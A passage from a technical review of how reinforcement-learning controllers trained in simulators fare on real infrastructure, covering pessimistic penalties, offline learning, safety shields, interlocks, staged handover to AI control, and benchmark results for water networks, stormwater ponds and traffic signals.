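The penalty $u(s,a)$ should be at least as large as the effect the simulator's error in that step could have on the return. By the argument behind the simulation lemma, simulated and real return differ by a discounted sum of these one-step effects. With a penalty this large, a policy's penalized return therefore can't exceed its real return.

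Let $U(\pi)$ be the total discounted penalty that a policy collects in the simulator. Its penalized return then lies between $J_{real}(\pi) - 2U(\pi)$ and $J_{real}(\pi)$. Training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return, so its real return is at least the penalized return of the best real policy $\pi^*$. This gives

$$J_{real}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{real}(\pi^*) - 2U(\pi^*).$$

The guarantee depends only on how uncertain the simulator is along the path the best policy would take. If the best way to run the network resembles what operators have already done, the utility loses little, however unreliable the simulator is elsewhere.

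A pessimistic method can reject good actions because they have rarely been tried. Suppose a water utility estimates from its records that pump A delivers 900 ± 10 m³ per hour and that pump B, which operators rarely use, delivers 950 ± 80. A method that subtracts the uncertainty compares 890 with 870 and chooses pump A. If pump B does deliver 950, this choice is wrong, and the utility will not collect the data to correct it while pump B stays off.

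Nobody knows the simulator's true error, so engineers must estimate $u$. One way is to fit several simulators to the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. This works for a pump that operators rarely use, but not for an error that all the simulators share, such as omitting a closed valve, so the penalty is close to zero where it is needed. Engineers also have to choose the penalty's weight. If it is too low, training can still exploit the simulator's errors, and if it is too high, the policy just imitates the operators.

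Kearns and Singh assume that a plan earns no reward once it enters an unknown state, which is an extreme form of pessimism. Robust training can have the same effect. If an action never appears in the data, Schnitzer and colleagues allow each of its transition probabilities to be anything from 0 to 1, so they train the policy as if that action led to the worst possible outcome.

### Learning from logs without a simulator

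*Offline reinforcement learning* avoids simulator errors by learning only from recorded operation. The logs contain the worn pump's actual flow of 900 m³ per hour.

But the maximum in the Bellman equation also covers actions that operators never took, and it tends to select those whose value the algorithm has overestimated. The heating and cooling controllers trained on narrow data had this problem.

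One remedy is to consider only actions that operators took in similar states. Another is to lower the estimated value of every action the logs don't support. Both keep the policy close to past practice. If operators always ran pump A for nine hours, the logs give an offline method no evidence that anything else would be better, whereas engineers could at least use a hydraulic model to look for alternatives.

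The method can still improve on the operators if they varied what they did. Suppose that on some nights they ran pump B until midnight and then pump A, and on other nights they did the reverse. The logs contain no full night of pump B, but they contain both halves of one. An offline method can join the two halves and learn that running pump B all night is cheaper. This works only if the tank levels at midnight overlap between the two kinds of night. After four hours, pump B has raised the tank 12.5 cm more than pump A would have, so the midnight levels have to vary by at least that much for other reasons.

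The policy also can't practise for events missing from the logs, such as a burst main or a heatwave. A utility may therefore want to test the finished policy in its hydraulic model before deploying it. This test is more informative than it would be for a policy trained in the simulator, because the policy couldn't have learned to exploit the model's errors during training.

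## Limiting what a learned policy can do in operation

Calibration and cautious training can both miss a harmful simulator error. For example, a crew may close a valve after calibration, or a pump may wear beyond the range used in training. A utility can reduce the damage from such errors by restricting what the policy can do once it controls the equipment.

### Computing the allowed actions

A *shield* is a check that blocks or replaces a policy's forbidden actions before they reach the equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the system. Its example rules include a minimum level for a water tank and a requirement that a valve stay open for at least three seconds.

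The shield has to look ahead, because an action can make a violation unavoidable long before the violation happens. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game against the environment. At each step the environment can make any move that the model permits, and the controller responds. A state is safe if the controller can avoid a violation from there, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if the action is certain to lead to another safe state.

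For the pump and tank, an engineer can work backwards from the morning. The tank has to reach 8 m by morning to stay above its 3 m floor. The simulated pump raises the level by 62.5 cm an hour. With $k$ hours left, the tank can still reach 8 m only if its level in metres is at least

$$L_k = 8 - 0.625\,k.$$

The shield lets the pump stay off for the next hour only if the level is at least $L_{k-1}$. If the tank is at 3 m nine hours before morning, the pump can stay off, because $L_8$ is 3 m. An hour later the pump has to start, because $L_7$ is 3.625 m. The shield also blocks pumping at 9.5 m, because another hour of pumping would take the tank above its 10 m maximum.

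The policy can choose any action within these limits, so it can still take advantage of cheap electricity. The shield checks only actions, so it works with any learning algorithm.

### Replacing a blocked action

A shield can act before the policy chooses an action, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterward, by replacing the chosen action if it isn't allowed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software of the first kind, which calculates the risk of every action in every state and produces a list of allowed actions at each step.

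An engineer who overwrites a policy's actions must choose replacements. Many machines are safe when they stop, but a water network with its pumps off eventually runs out of water. The replacement action must therefore be to pump when the tank is near its minimum level and to stop pumping when it is near its maximum. If the shield allows either pump A or pump B, it can pick the one with the higher estimated value.

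The policy should also train with the shield in place. Otherwise it may keep choosing actions that the shield blocks. For example, if the policy never starts the pump, the shield has to start it at the last possible moment every night, and the utility ends up with a schedule that has not been optimised. Operators should therefore log blocked actions and investigate if they become frequent.

### A stormwater pond

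In *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021) calculated a set of safe actions for a pond near Aarhus, Denmark. The pond collects rain from streets and roofs and releases it into a stream. An overflow can cause flooding downstream, but holding more water in the pond gives dirt more time to settle before the water reaches the stream.

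The existing outlet limits the flow to a fixed 95 litres per second. In the study, a controller could choose a quarter of that flow, the same flow or one and a half times as much. It could change the valve only once an hour because of power constraints.

Goorden and colleagues based their rain forecast on five showers that fell between 5 and 7 September 2019. They let the length and intensity of each shower, and the length of the dry period before it, differ from the record by up to about 10 percent. For every situation, a program called Uppaal Stratego first found all the valve settings from which the pond could still avoid an overflow under any weather within these ranges, however unlikely. Reinforcement learning then chose among these settings to let as much dirt settle as possible.

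The study measures settling with a penalty that grows at a rate of $1 - w/W$, where $w$ is the water level above the pond's permanent level and $W$ is 300 cm, the level at which the pond overflows. The penalty therefore grows more slowly when the pond is fuller.

| Starting level | Cost with fixed outflow | Cost with learned control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2,945 | 2,409 (18% lower) |
| 100 cm | 2,026 | 2,480 (22% higher) |
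| 150 cm | – | no safe strategy |

When the pond started at 100 cm, one of ten simulated runs with the fixed outflow overflowed. The learned controller avoided overflow by keeping the water lower, so less dirt settled. When the pond started at 0 cm, there was room to hold back more water, and more dirt settled. When it started at 150 cm, the worst rain in the forecast range would make it overflow at any valve setting. Goorden and colleagues suggest using this result as a warning, so that operators can release water early or take precautions downstream.

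The guarantee applies only to the model. The model assumes a constant outflow at each valve setting, although Goorden and colleagues acknowledge that the real flow depends on the water level. They had not validated the method with real data, and say measurements of pond levels are scarce. If a partly blocked outlet released 10 percent less water at the largest setting than the model assumes, the pond would be about 22 cm higher than predicted after a day of draining. A strategy that keeps the water 10 cm below the edge in the model would then let the real pond overflow.

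The published inputs also don't match the results. The five showers add up to about 5.4 mm of rain. Over the stated catchment of 0.59 hectares, that is 32 m³, which would raise the pond by less than 1 cm. Yet in the run that overflowed, the level rose from 100 to 300 cm. Either the paper contains a misprinted input or the model contains a wrong one. Uppaal Stratego can't detect a wrong input, because it takes the model as given.

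### When the shield has the same error as the simulator

The same weakness appears with the worn pump, which raises the tank by only 56.25 cm an hour. A shield that uses the simulated flow lets the policy wait until eight hours before morning to start pumping. After one hour of pumping the level is 3.56 m, but the shield's calculation requires 3.63 m. The tank is already outside the safe range, and pumping for the remaining hours brings it only to 7.5 m. The tank ends the day at 2.5 m, the same level as without a shield.

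A shield that uses the training simulator's model can still stop a badly trained policy, but it gives little protection against errors in that model. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model that includes everything the real system might do. If the pump could deliver between 850 and 1,050 m³ per hour, the engineer should use 850 to calculate when pumping has to start and 1,050 to calculate when it has to stop.

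With hourly decisions and a starting level of 3 m, the pump then has to start ten hours before morning. If it really delivers 900 m³ per hour, the tank passes 8 m after nine hours, and the policy can switch the pump off. This caution adds little to the electricity bill because the shield checks the level every hour. It would add more if electricity were cheap for only the last eight hours of the night.

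The utility can also keep spare water in the tank. A 10 percent flow error over an 8,000 m³ refill is 800 m³, or 0.5 m of level. If the utility raises the working floor to 3.5 m and runs the pump for eight hours, the tank is still at 3 m after the first day. This margin covers only one night, because a second night on the same schedule lowers the tank to 2.5 m.

A policy that recalculates the hours of pumping each evening would need a lasting margin of about 56 cm, because its evening level settles that far below the working floor. Extra water also stays in the tank longer, so it is less fresh.

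### Shields that allow for uncertainty

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the range of possible behaviour from data. For each state $s$, they bound the probability of a violation under the best policy and the worst model in that range. The tightest such bound satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\,\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

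with $\beta = 1$ in every state that breaks the safety rule. This resembles the robust Bellman equation, with the probability of a violation in place of the return.

The utility sets a risk budget, such as a 1 percent chance that the tank falls below its floor during a week. Suppose that, in the worst case, an action is equally likely to lead to a state where $\beta$ is 0.2 percent or one where it is 1.6 percent. The average is 0.9 percent, which is within the budget, so the shield can allow the action. It then gives each state its own budget, for example 0.3 and 1.7 percent, so that the average is still 1 percent. The shield judges the next action against the budget of the state that was reached.

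In the experiments, these shields kept the risk within the limit on systems whose transition probabilities were unknown. Shields that relied on a single best estimate could let the risk exceed the limit. Returns improved as more data narrowed the range.

The guarantee applies to a real network only if the data come from that network. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow data from a simulator, but a million samples from a simulator with the old pump curve would produce a very narrow range around 1,000 m³ per hour. The shield would then rely on a wrong flow estimate with almost no margin for error.

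Even a good model becomes outdated. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a method that updates the model from observations and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update came after 1,000 episodes and had the largest effect. If each episode lasted a day, a utility would wait almost three years for that update, so the initial shield has to be cautious. An update can also change the allowed actions so much that the policy effectively faces a different system, so engineers should retest the policy with the updated shield.

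### Starting from schedules that operators have used

Patel and colleagues instead limit the policy with a hybrid method that uses a past schedule for most of the day and lets a learned agent replace part of that schedule.

The method first searches the utility's records from 2019 to 2023 for the moment that best matches the current tank levels, stored volume and expected demand. It then proposes the schedule of settings that operators used at that time. If a simulator predicts that this schedule would take a tank outside its limits in the next 24 hours, the agent supplies the settings for part of that period.

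Patel and colleagues first tested two agents without the historical schedule, in 330 cases from the records of the six-tank network. In the table, "amount outside limits" is the total amount by which tank levels were above or below their limits.

| Agent's goal | Number of violations | Amount outside limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tanks within limits | 93% lower | 90% lower | 1.1% higher |
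| Keep tanks within limits and reduce cost | 87% lower | 88% lower | 0.2% lower |

These figures compare simulated tank levels with recorded ones and don't describe the hybrid method. Patel and colleagues report much smaller improvements for that method, which they tested on periods when the simulator predicted a violation. They measured the amount outside limits both while the agent was in control and afterwards.

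| When the agent takes over | Reduction while in control | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0 to 2 | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Hours 12 to 14 | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| During the predicted violation | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| From the start of the violation to a calculated end | 23.1% | 14.8% |
| From a calculated start to a calculated end | 29.4% | 10.2% |

Letting the agent start before the violation gave the best result while it was in control, but reduced the benefit afterwards. Calculating only the takeover's end time gave the largest improvement for the rest of the day.

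All these improvements were measured in a simulator that is itself a machine-learning model. Patel and colleagues plot its percentage error against recorded tank levels over 24 hours but give no figure for it in the text, so it is hard to tell whether a 15 or 20 percent improvement would hold on the real network. The hybrid experiments also don't test the claim that simulator errors mislead agents. All the researchers worked for Autodesk, which sells software to water utilities through its Innovyze business, so an independent trial would be valuable.

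The simulator also determines when the agent takes over. If it wrongly predicts a violation, the agent replaces a schedule that would have worked. If it overstates the pump's flow, it can fail to predict a real shortage, and the agent never takes over. The historical schedule does not protect against that shortage if it dates from before the pump wore out.

The hybrid method limits how long the agent's errors can build up. With the worn pump, a two-hour takeover leaves the tank 12.5 cm lower than predicted, compared with 50 cm after eight hours.

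### Interlocks, switching limits and fallback control

An *interlock* is a fixed rule that overrides other commands when a measurement reaches a set value. For example, a float switch can start the pump when the tank gets too low. It works regardless of the flow the simulator assumed, but it responds only to the current level, so the engineer has to set the trigger level for the worst hours. Suppose customers draw 1,200 m³ per hour for three hours in the morning and the worn pump supplies 900. The tank falls by 56 cm even with the pump running, so the switch has to trip at about 3.6 m to protect the 3 m floor. The interlock should also have its own sensor, because if it shares a gauge with the policy and that gauge reads 20 cm too high, it will trip too late.

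Limiting how often a policy can change settings protects pumps and pipes from abrupt changes, whose effects a steady-state simulator leaves out. Patel and colleagues allowed one agent to change its settings only every two hours, or 12 times a day instead of 96. In 40 test cases, this agent reduced violations by 60 percent compared with the historical record, while an agent without the limit reduced them by 80 percent. The cost saving was 0.25 percent with the limit and 0.56 percent without it.

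A switching limit can also delay a necessary correction. If customers draw 1,000 m³ per hour and the limit keeps the pump off for two hours, the German tank falls by 1.25 m. The limit should therefore apply to the policy but not to interlocks or operators.

When the policy can no longer be trusted, a simpler controller, such as the level-based rules many utilities already use, should take over automatically. Sensible triggers include a missing sensor reading, an alarm for persistent prediction errors, and a tank level outside the shield's safe range.

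The policy has to leave the network in a state from which the fallback controller can recover. In the example, if the policy hands over control with the tank at 3.1 m just before the morning peak, the fallback rules start the pump at once, but the tank still falls to about 2.5 m. An engineer can prevent this by designing the shield to treat a state as safe only if the fallback rules alone could keep the tank above its floor from there.

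Manual operation may not last long as a backup. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure is third-hand, taken from an industry coalition's report that the technology blog The IT Nerd (2026) described in *New report urges stronger OT security*, and it covers more than water utilities. It is still a reason to keep the old automatic rules in working order.

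### From advice to control

Official guidance, which is voluntary, supports a gradual handover. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the systems, including SCADA, that monitor and control physical equipment.

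CISA advises operators to test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. It recommends limiting AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and log the system's decisions under a separate identity, which would let investigators distinguish the policy's commands from an operator's. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

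It also recommends validating AI models in simulation before deployment, but this would not reveal the worn pump if the test simulator used the same outdated pump curve.

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned NIST profile with more specific guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. Its examples include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors, according to the standards body ANSI (2026).

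CISA leaves owners to choose the thresholds. For the tank example, a utility might use the following stages, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | What the policy may do | Move forward after | Move back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record its choices | 30 days without input faults or forbidden commands | – |
| Advice | Propose schedules to operators | 30 accepted schedules with the morning level within 15 cm of the prediction | Repeated input faults or forbidden commands |
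| Limited authority | Change the usual nine hours of pumping by up to one hour | 60 nights, some with high demand, without an interlock trip | One interlock trip or a morning level 25 cm too low |
| Wider authority | Choose any schedule the shield allows | – | One interlock trip or a persistent-error alarm |

The advice stage would expose the worn pump on the first night that operators accepted an eight-hour schedule. The simulator would predict 8 m but the gauge would show 7.5 m, and operators could run the pump for another hour if they had left time for it. Shadow mode would miss the problem, and the advice stage reveals no more than shadow mode if operators accept only proposals that match their own plans. The 30 accepted schedules should therefore include some that operators would not have chosen themselves.

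Even with limited authority, the policy could shorten pumping from nine hours to eight. With the worn pump, that would use up the 0.5 m margin in one night. The policy's authority should therefore expire each morning, and the utility should renew it only if the measured level matches the prediction.

The utility would need about 300 independent nights without a shortage to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy causes shortages on 1 percent of nights. The difference between predicted and measured levels is more useful because it provides a new value every night and can reveal an error before that error causes a shortage.

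Moving back should require less evidence than moving forward. An unnecessary return to the old rules costs the utility some of its electricity savings for a few days, while a late return could leave customers without water. The policy should also return to the advice stage after retraining or a pump replacement, because the results from earlier nights came from a different policy or network.

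## What controlled comparisons and field trials have found

To measure the sim-to-real gap, researchers must score the same policy both in the simulator used to train it and somewhere else. Studies of water networks usually report only the score from the training simulator.

### Water controllers tested in their own simulators

In *Gym4ReaL*'s simulated water network, a learned controller chooses which pumps to run. Its reward is the share of customer demand met, minus a penalty for the risk of overflowing a tank. Over 20 test episodes, it scored higher than the network's default level-based rules, random switching, and two rules that each keep a single pump running, and its results varied little. But EPANET simulated both the training and the test, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real performance. *Gym4ReaL*'s documentation warns that a strong score does not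 guarantee the same performance in a real deployment.

The share of demand met is a meaningful score only with pressure-driven analysis, because it is always 100 percent under EPANET's default setting.

In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Water Distribution Systems with Large Action Spaces and Uncertainties* (2024), Belfadil, Modesto and colleagues tested their pressure controller, DRL-EPANET, on hydraulic models of ten real networks, sometimes with random pipe breaks. The test has the same limitation, because the pipe layouts are real but the EPANET simulator calculated the results.

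The worn pump example shows how misleading such a result can be. In a training simulator test, pumping for eight hours instead of nine would save 11 percent of the electricity and cause no shortage. Adding more test days or random demands would not reveal the error, because every test would use the same pump curve.

Computing time may be one reason researchers rarely test in a second simulator. One episode of the *Gym4ReaL* water network takes about 73 seconds on a laptop processor, because its simulator, EPANET, was not built for reinforcement learning. A thousand training episodes would take about 20 hours. Changing 20 parameters one at a time and retraining the policy after each change would take 17 days on that machine.

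### A sewer controller that reads weather warnings

Sewer operators have few sensors in their networks, so a controller that needs water levels from the whole network may work only in simulation. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to compensate for the missing measurements with official weather warnings. The controller uses large language models, rather than reinforcement learning, to read the warnings and choose pump settings with the help of written operating advice.

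One test compared a new controller with the existing rules on a calibrated computer model of a sewer network in eastern China, with seven pumps at two stations. The existing rules start a pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level. Over ten recorded storms, they let a total of about 1,166,000 m³ of water flood the streets or overflow from the sewers. The new controller reduced this to 264,000 m³, mainly by starting the pumps before the rain arrived.

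They also tested model predictive control, which simulates many possible pump settings at each step and applies the best one. This method let out only 172,000 m³, but it had two unrealistic advantages. It received the water level at every point in the network, while the language-model controller received measurements from 13 points. It also made its predictions with the same model that was used to simulate the real sewers.

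All ten storms came with an official warning. The test therefore didn't cover storms without one, when a controller that relies on warnings would be most likely to fail. The rainfall data were also hourly, which can obscure a short cloudburst.

Tian and colleagues replaced words in the controller's instructions with synonyms and repeated the simulations. Even with the most stable of four language models, the results varied by about 5 percent of their average. An engineer would have to treat the instructions as part of the policy and retest the controller after editing them.

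### A benchmark with 18 remedies

Al Rafi and colleagues carried out a kind of comparison for traffic signals that water research lacks. They trained policies in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real streets. Their ten road networks come from five places in the United States, Germany and China, and each has between one and 16 sets of signals.

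They first adjusted the simulated vehicles until the same policy produced nearly the same average travel time in SUMO and CityFlow, with remaining differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they changed SUMO in 33 ways, such as adding sensor noise or delaying the signals. For most of these changes, the gap is the average travel time in SUMO minus the average in CityFlow, so a larger gap means a worse result.

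They tested 18 remedies on two learned controllers: DQN, a general value-based method that uses a neural network, and PressLight, a method designed for traffic signals. Each remedy could use up to 300 hour-long training episodes, at most 100 of them in SUMO. On real streets, those 100 episodes would mean up to 100 hours of traffic controlled by a policy still in training.

The benchmark's scoring favours the remedies. For most of them, the reported result is the average of the five best versions of the policy from up to 100 evaluations in SUMO, while direct transfer, which uses no remedy, gets only one evaluation. A city could not try 100 versions on its streets and keep the best five. So when a remedy does worse than direct transfer, the result is more convincing than when it does better.

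### Delayed commands

Delay caused the largest gaps. In the simulator used for training, the signals changed as soon as the policy issued a command. In SUMO, they changed 20 to 60 seconds later, as can happen at junctions with a countdown display. The policy made a decision every ten seconds, so it had issued two to six more commands by the time one took effect.

The table shows the gaps for DQN at a single junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the average travel time in CityFlow was 143 seconds.

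| Delay | Direct transfer | Training with a delay, no prediction | Delayed-Q | PRLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 373 s | 366 s | 24 s | 32 s |
| 30 s | 466 s | 440 s | 44 s | 46 s |
| 40 s | 565 s | 509 s | 68 s | 63 s |

Delayed-Q and PRLight both predict the traffic at the time a command will take effect, and choose the command to suit it. With a 20-second delay, Delayed-Q removed 94 percent of the gap. Both methods always assumed a 20-second delay, but they still removed most of the gap when the real delay was 40 seconds.

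Adding the delay to the training simulator without any prediction hardly helped. A policy trained this way still observes only the current queues, not the commands that have yet to take effect, so it can't distinguish a junction that needs another command from one where the right command is already pending. Here, making the simulator more accurate did little without also changing what the policy could observe or predict.

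A pump controller could have the same problem. Suppose it acts every minute, but the pump takes five minutes to start. The tank's water level keeps falling after the command, so the controller may start an unnecessary second pump. The policy could learn to wait if its input included the pending command.

The finding that delay is the most harmful error may not apply to water networks with large tanks. The level of a large tank hardly changes in a few minutes, whereas a 20-second delay at a traffic signal can change which queue gets a green light.

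Al Rafi and colleagues studied a second action mismatch, in which SUMO enforced real rules about which signal changes are allowed. In three of the five settings, these rules forbade about 43 percent of the changes, and SUMO ignored any forbidden command. This mismatch caused some of the smallest gaps. Domain randomization and grounded action transformation both reduced the gaps, and adding a shield that replaced forbidden commands with allowed ones reduced them further. The shield worked well here because it had the exact rules, whereas a shield for a pump has to rely on an estimate of the flow.

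### Noisy, short-sighted and broken sensors

For sensor errors, the best remedy depended on the road network. The next table gives average travel times in seconds for DQN when SUMO added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 to its readings. *Reconstruction* uses a neural network to estimate the true readings from the noisy ones and passes the estimates to the policy. The last two columns give results for controllers that do not learn. The timetable gives each signal phase 30 seconds, and MaxPressure gives green where the difference between the queues before and after the junction is largest.

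| Network | CityFlow, no noise | Direct transfer | Reconstruction | Domain randomization | Timetable | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 16 signals | 76 | 240 | 113 | 134 | 133 | 95 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 125 | 437 | 237 | 158 | 194 | 156 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 30 | 43 | 53 | 85 | 54 | 49 |

Reconstruction worked better than domain randomization in Tempe, but much worse in Bullhead City. MaxPressure, a simple rule, beat both remedies in these two networks. A study that compared each remedy only with direct transfer would report large improvements there and leave out the better result from MaxPressure. In Ingolstadt, the noise did little harm, and all six remedies made the policy worse.

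Limited sensor range did more harm. When the sensors at a single junction in Bullhead City covered only the last 100 m before the stop line, the average travel time under direct transfer rose from 118 to 2,333 seconds, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour. With reconstruction, 1,373 got through, and the average time was 127 seconds. MaxPressure averaged 123 seconds with the same sensor range, so the limited range alone did not make the junction hard to control. The learned policy had probably come to depend on data about vehicles further away.

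Reconstruction can't always recover what the sensors miss. On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, limiting the sensors' range to 50 m raised the average travel time under direct transfer to 1,083 seconds. Reconstruction was the best remedy and reduced it to 985 seconds, but the average was 559 seconds under the timetable, which uses no sensors.

With broken sensors, direct transfer did better than all six remedies at one junction but far worse than the best of them at another. In both tests, each lane's detector had a 50 percent chance of reading zero for the whole episode. At the single junction in Tempe, the gap was 12 seconds under direct transfer and 90 to 342 seconds under the remedies. At the single junction in Bullhead City, direct transfer let only 53 vehicles through, while the best remedies let through almost 1,200.

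Chance may explain part of this contrast, because the results depend on which detectors fail. At four of the five single junctions, direct transfer had exactly the same gap at a 5 percent failure rate as at 20 percent, probably because the random draw disabled the same detectors both times. Direct transfer was evaluated only once per setting, so a lucky draw can make it look robust.

The question matters in practice because traffic detectors often fail. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed an average of 29 percent of their measurements.

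Across all the sensor settings, reconstruction had a smaller median gap than the four methods that give the policy a summary of the readings designed to stay the same when the readings are corrupted. Reconstruction and predicting the effect of a delay both estimate what has changed instead of making the policy ignore it. Al Rafi and colleagues found that estimating the change worked better in several parts of the benchmark, but not all.

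A plausible reason is that a policy can become insensitive to a change only by discarding information. If it learns to rely less on all queue readings because some are wrong, it also responds less to the correct ones. A good estimate keeps the useful part of the reading. For a pump, this would favour estimating the current flow from meter readings over training a single cautious schedule for every possible flow.

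### Changes in driving and in the goal

The benchmark created transition mismatches by changing how vehicles move. In the snow setting, for example, acceleration fell from 2.6 to 0.5 m/s². Under direct transfer, average travel time at the single Tempe junction was 1,179 seconds in snow, compared with 159 seconds in the mildest setting.

One remedy estimates the driving parameters from runs in SUMO and trains on simulators that match them. One test applied it to PressLight on a network of seven junctions in Ingolstadt.

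| Setting | Gap with direct transfer | Gap with estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | 39 s | 48 s |
| Heavy load | 42 s | 46 s |
| Rain | 54 s | 58 s |
| Snow | 333 s | 97 s |

In this network, the remedy added a few seconds in the three milder settings and saved almost four minutes in the severe one. A city with little snow might reasonably decide not to use it.

Across all networks, domain randomization recovered about as much as estimating the parameters did, but without any runs in SUMO, which is a considerable advantage for a utility that can't experiment on its network. The basic version of grounded action transformation recovered almost nothing on average, but two later versions did about as well as the other remedies. On a network of three junctions in Cologne with heavily loaded vehicles, the basic version increased DQN's gap from 183 to 340 seconds, while the version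 designed for several junctions reduced it to 61 seconds.

To test the reward mismatch, Al Rafi and colleagues scored the policies in SUMO on a goal that CityFlow could not fully calculate, such as lower emissions or fewer near-collisions. They measured regret against a policy trained directly on that goal in SUMO. One of the three remedies estimates how much weight the hidden goal gives to each factor, then retrains the policy. It improved on direct transfer overall, while the other two did worse.

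The successful remedy had an extra safeguard. It kept the original policy as a candidate and deployed whichever policy scored best, so it could never do worse than direct transfer, even if its estimated weights were useless. In the other two remedies, the candidates included only the policies they had trained. A utility could add the same safeguard with little effort by including its existing pump schedule in every comparison.

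The benchmark's original fairness goal was also flawed. It scored policies by comparing how many vehicles each approach to a junction had served, so a complete traffic jam, where every approach serves none, earned an excellent score. A policy that blocked the junction scored better than one that shared the green time fairly. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

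The largest gaps tended to occur on congested networks, much as the errors of hydraulic models grow under heavy load. However, the busy single junction in Tempe had some of the smallest gaps. Al Rafi and colleagues ranked congestion by average travel time, which also depends on how far vehicles travel.

They report that the gaps remaining after the best remedy in each case were within a factor of two of each other for DQN and PressLight in 76 percent of cases. Without a remedy, the gaps could be very different. With mild sensor noise on the three-junction network in Bullhead City, the gap was 120 seconds for DQN and 2,080 seconds for PressLight. With slightly more noise on the city's single-junction network, it was 989 seconds for DQN and 11 seconds for PressLight. A city therefore can't assume that its controller will tolerate an error just because a different one did.

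All the results come from one random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The published margins of error measure only how much the five best versions from a single training run differed. Retraining the policy could change the results by an unknown amount, so small differences between remedies may be due to chance.

The researchers also introduced each type of mismatch separately. Some settings combine several sensor faults, but none combines a faulty sensor with a delayed command or snow. On a real street, these can happen together, and a remedy for one could make another worse. For example, a method that predicts the effect of a delayed command needs accurate sensor readings.

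A more basic limitation is that the experiments ran in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and not on real streets. The researchers chose each error, so they could select remedies designed for it. Choosing a remedy is much harder for a utility whose simulator omits a closed valve that nobody remembers.

The benchmark also can't show whether training exploited CityFlow's errors. For the sensor, action and transition mismatches, it includes no policy trained from the start in the altered version of SUMO, so a large gap could mean either that the policy relied on something false or that the new conditions were difficult for any controller. The MaxPressure results rule out the second explanation in some cases, such as the junction with the 100 m sensor range, but they don't show that training for a high return led the policy to exploit the error.

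### From a game emulator to a camera and keyboard

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* replaces the second simulator with physical equipment. The researchers trained an agent to play Atari games in an emulator, a program that reproduces the games. The agent then played on a separate computer, watching the screen through a camera and controlling the game through an emulated keyboard. The parts cost less than $400, not counting the two computers.

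The agent's performance fell by 1,160 percent of human level, which was possible only because it had played far better than a person in the emulator. Another agent, trained directly on the equipment with DQN, reached about 49 percent of human level after 10 million steps.

Because the rules of the game are the same in both places, most of the loss must come from the camera images, the keyboard and the timing. A perfect model of the game would not have prevented it. Similarly, a perfectly calibrated hydraulic model would not protect a pump policy from a faulty level gauge or a late command.

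The size of the drop is weak evidence about infrastructure. An agent can lose the game in a fraction of a second, whereas a large tank takes hours to empty. The agent had to interpret camera images, while a pump controller usually receives a few numbers from SCADA. The game also had no shield or operator to stop a bad action.

Training on real equipment avoids the sim-to-real gap but is slow. At the games' normal speed, the 200 million frames that researchers often use for Atari would take more than 38 days. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* also describes a laboratory where seven robot arms learned to pick up objects from 580,000 real attempts. The researchers could tolerate hundreds of thousands of failures because each one meant only a dropped object, but a water utility can't leave its customers without water for even a few nights.

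### Trials on working equipment

Policies trained in a simulator can work on real equipment. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a nuclear fusion experiment in which DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator, then used it to control the shape of the plasma in a real reactor by adjusting the magnetic coils. The simulator was evidently accurate enough for that task, but few infrastructure operators have one with as much research behind it.

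Heating is an example closer to water supply. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Whole Building Energy Model for HVAC Optimal Control*, trained a policy in a calibrated EnergyPlus model of an office building and then let it control the building's heating. They estimated that it reduced heating demand by 16.7 percent compared with the building's previous control rules. This is direct evidence that simulator training can produce a useful policy, but it doesn't show how much calibration contributed, because they did not also deploy a policy trained in an uncalibrated model.

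Later trials relied more on data from the site itself. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a building-equipment company, at two commercial sites. The controller learned from the sites' operating data and rejected actions it predicted would break their operating limits. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. The companies that built and supplied the system measured these savings themselves.

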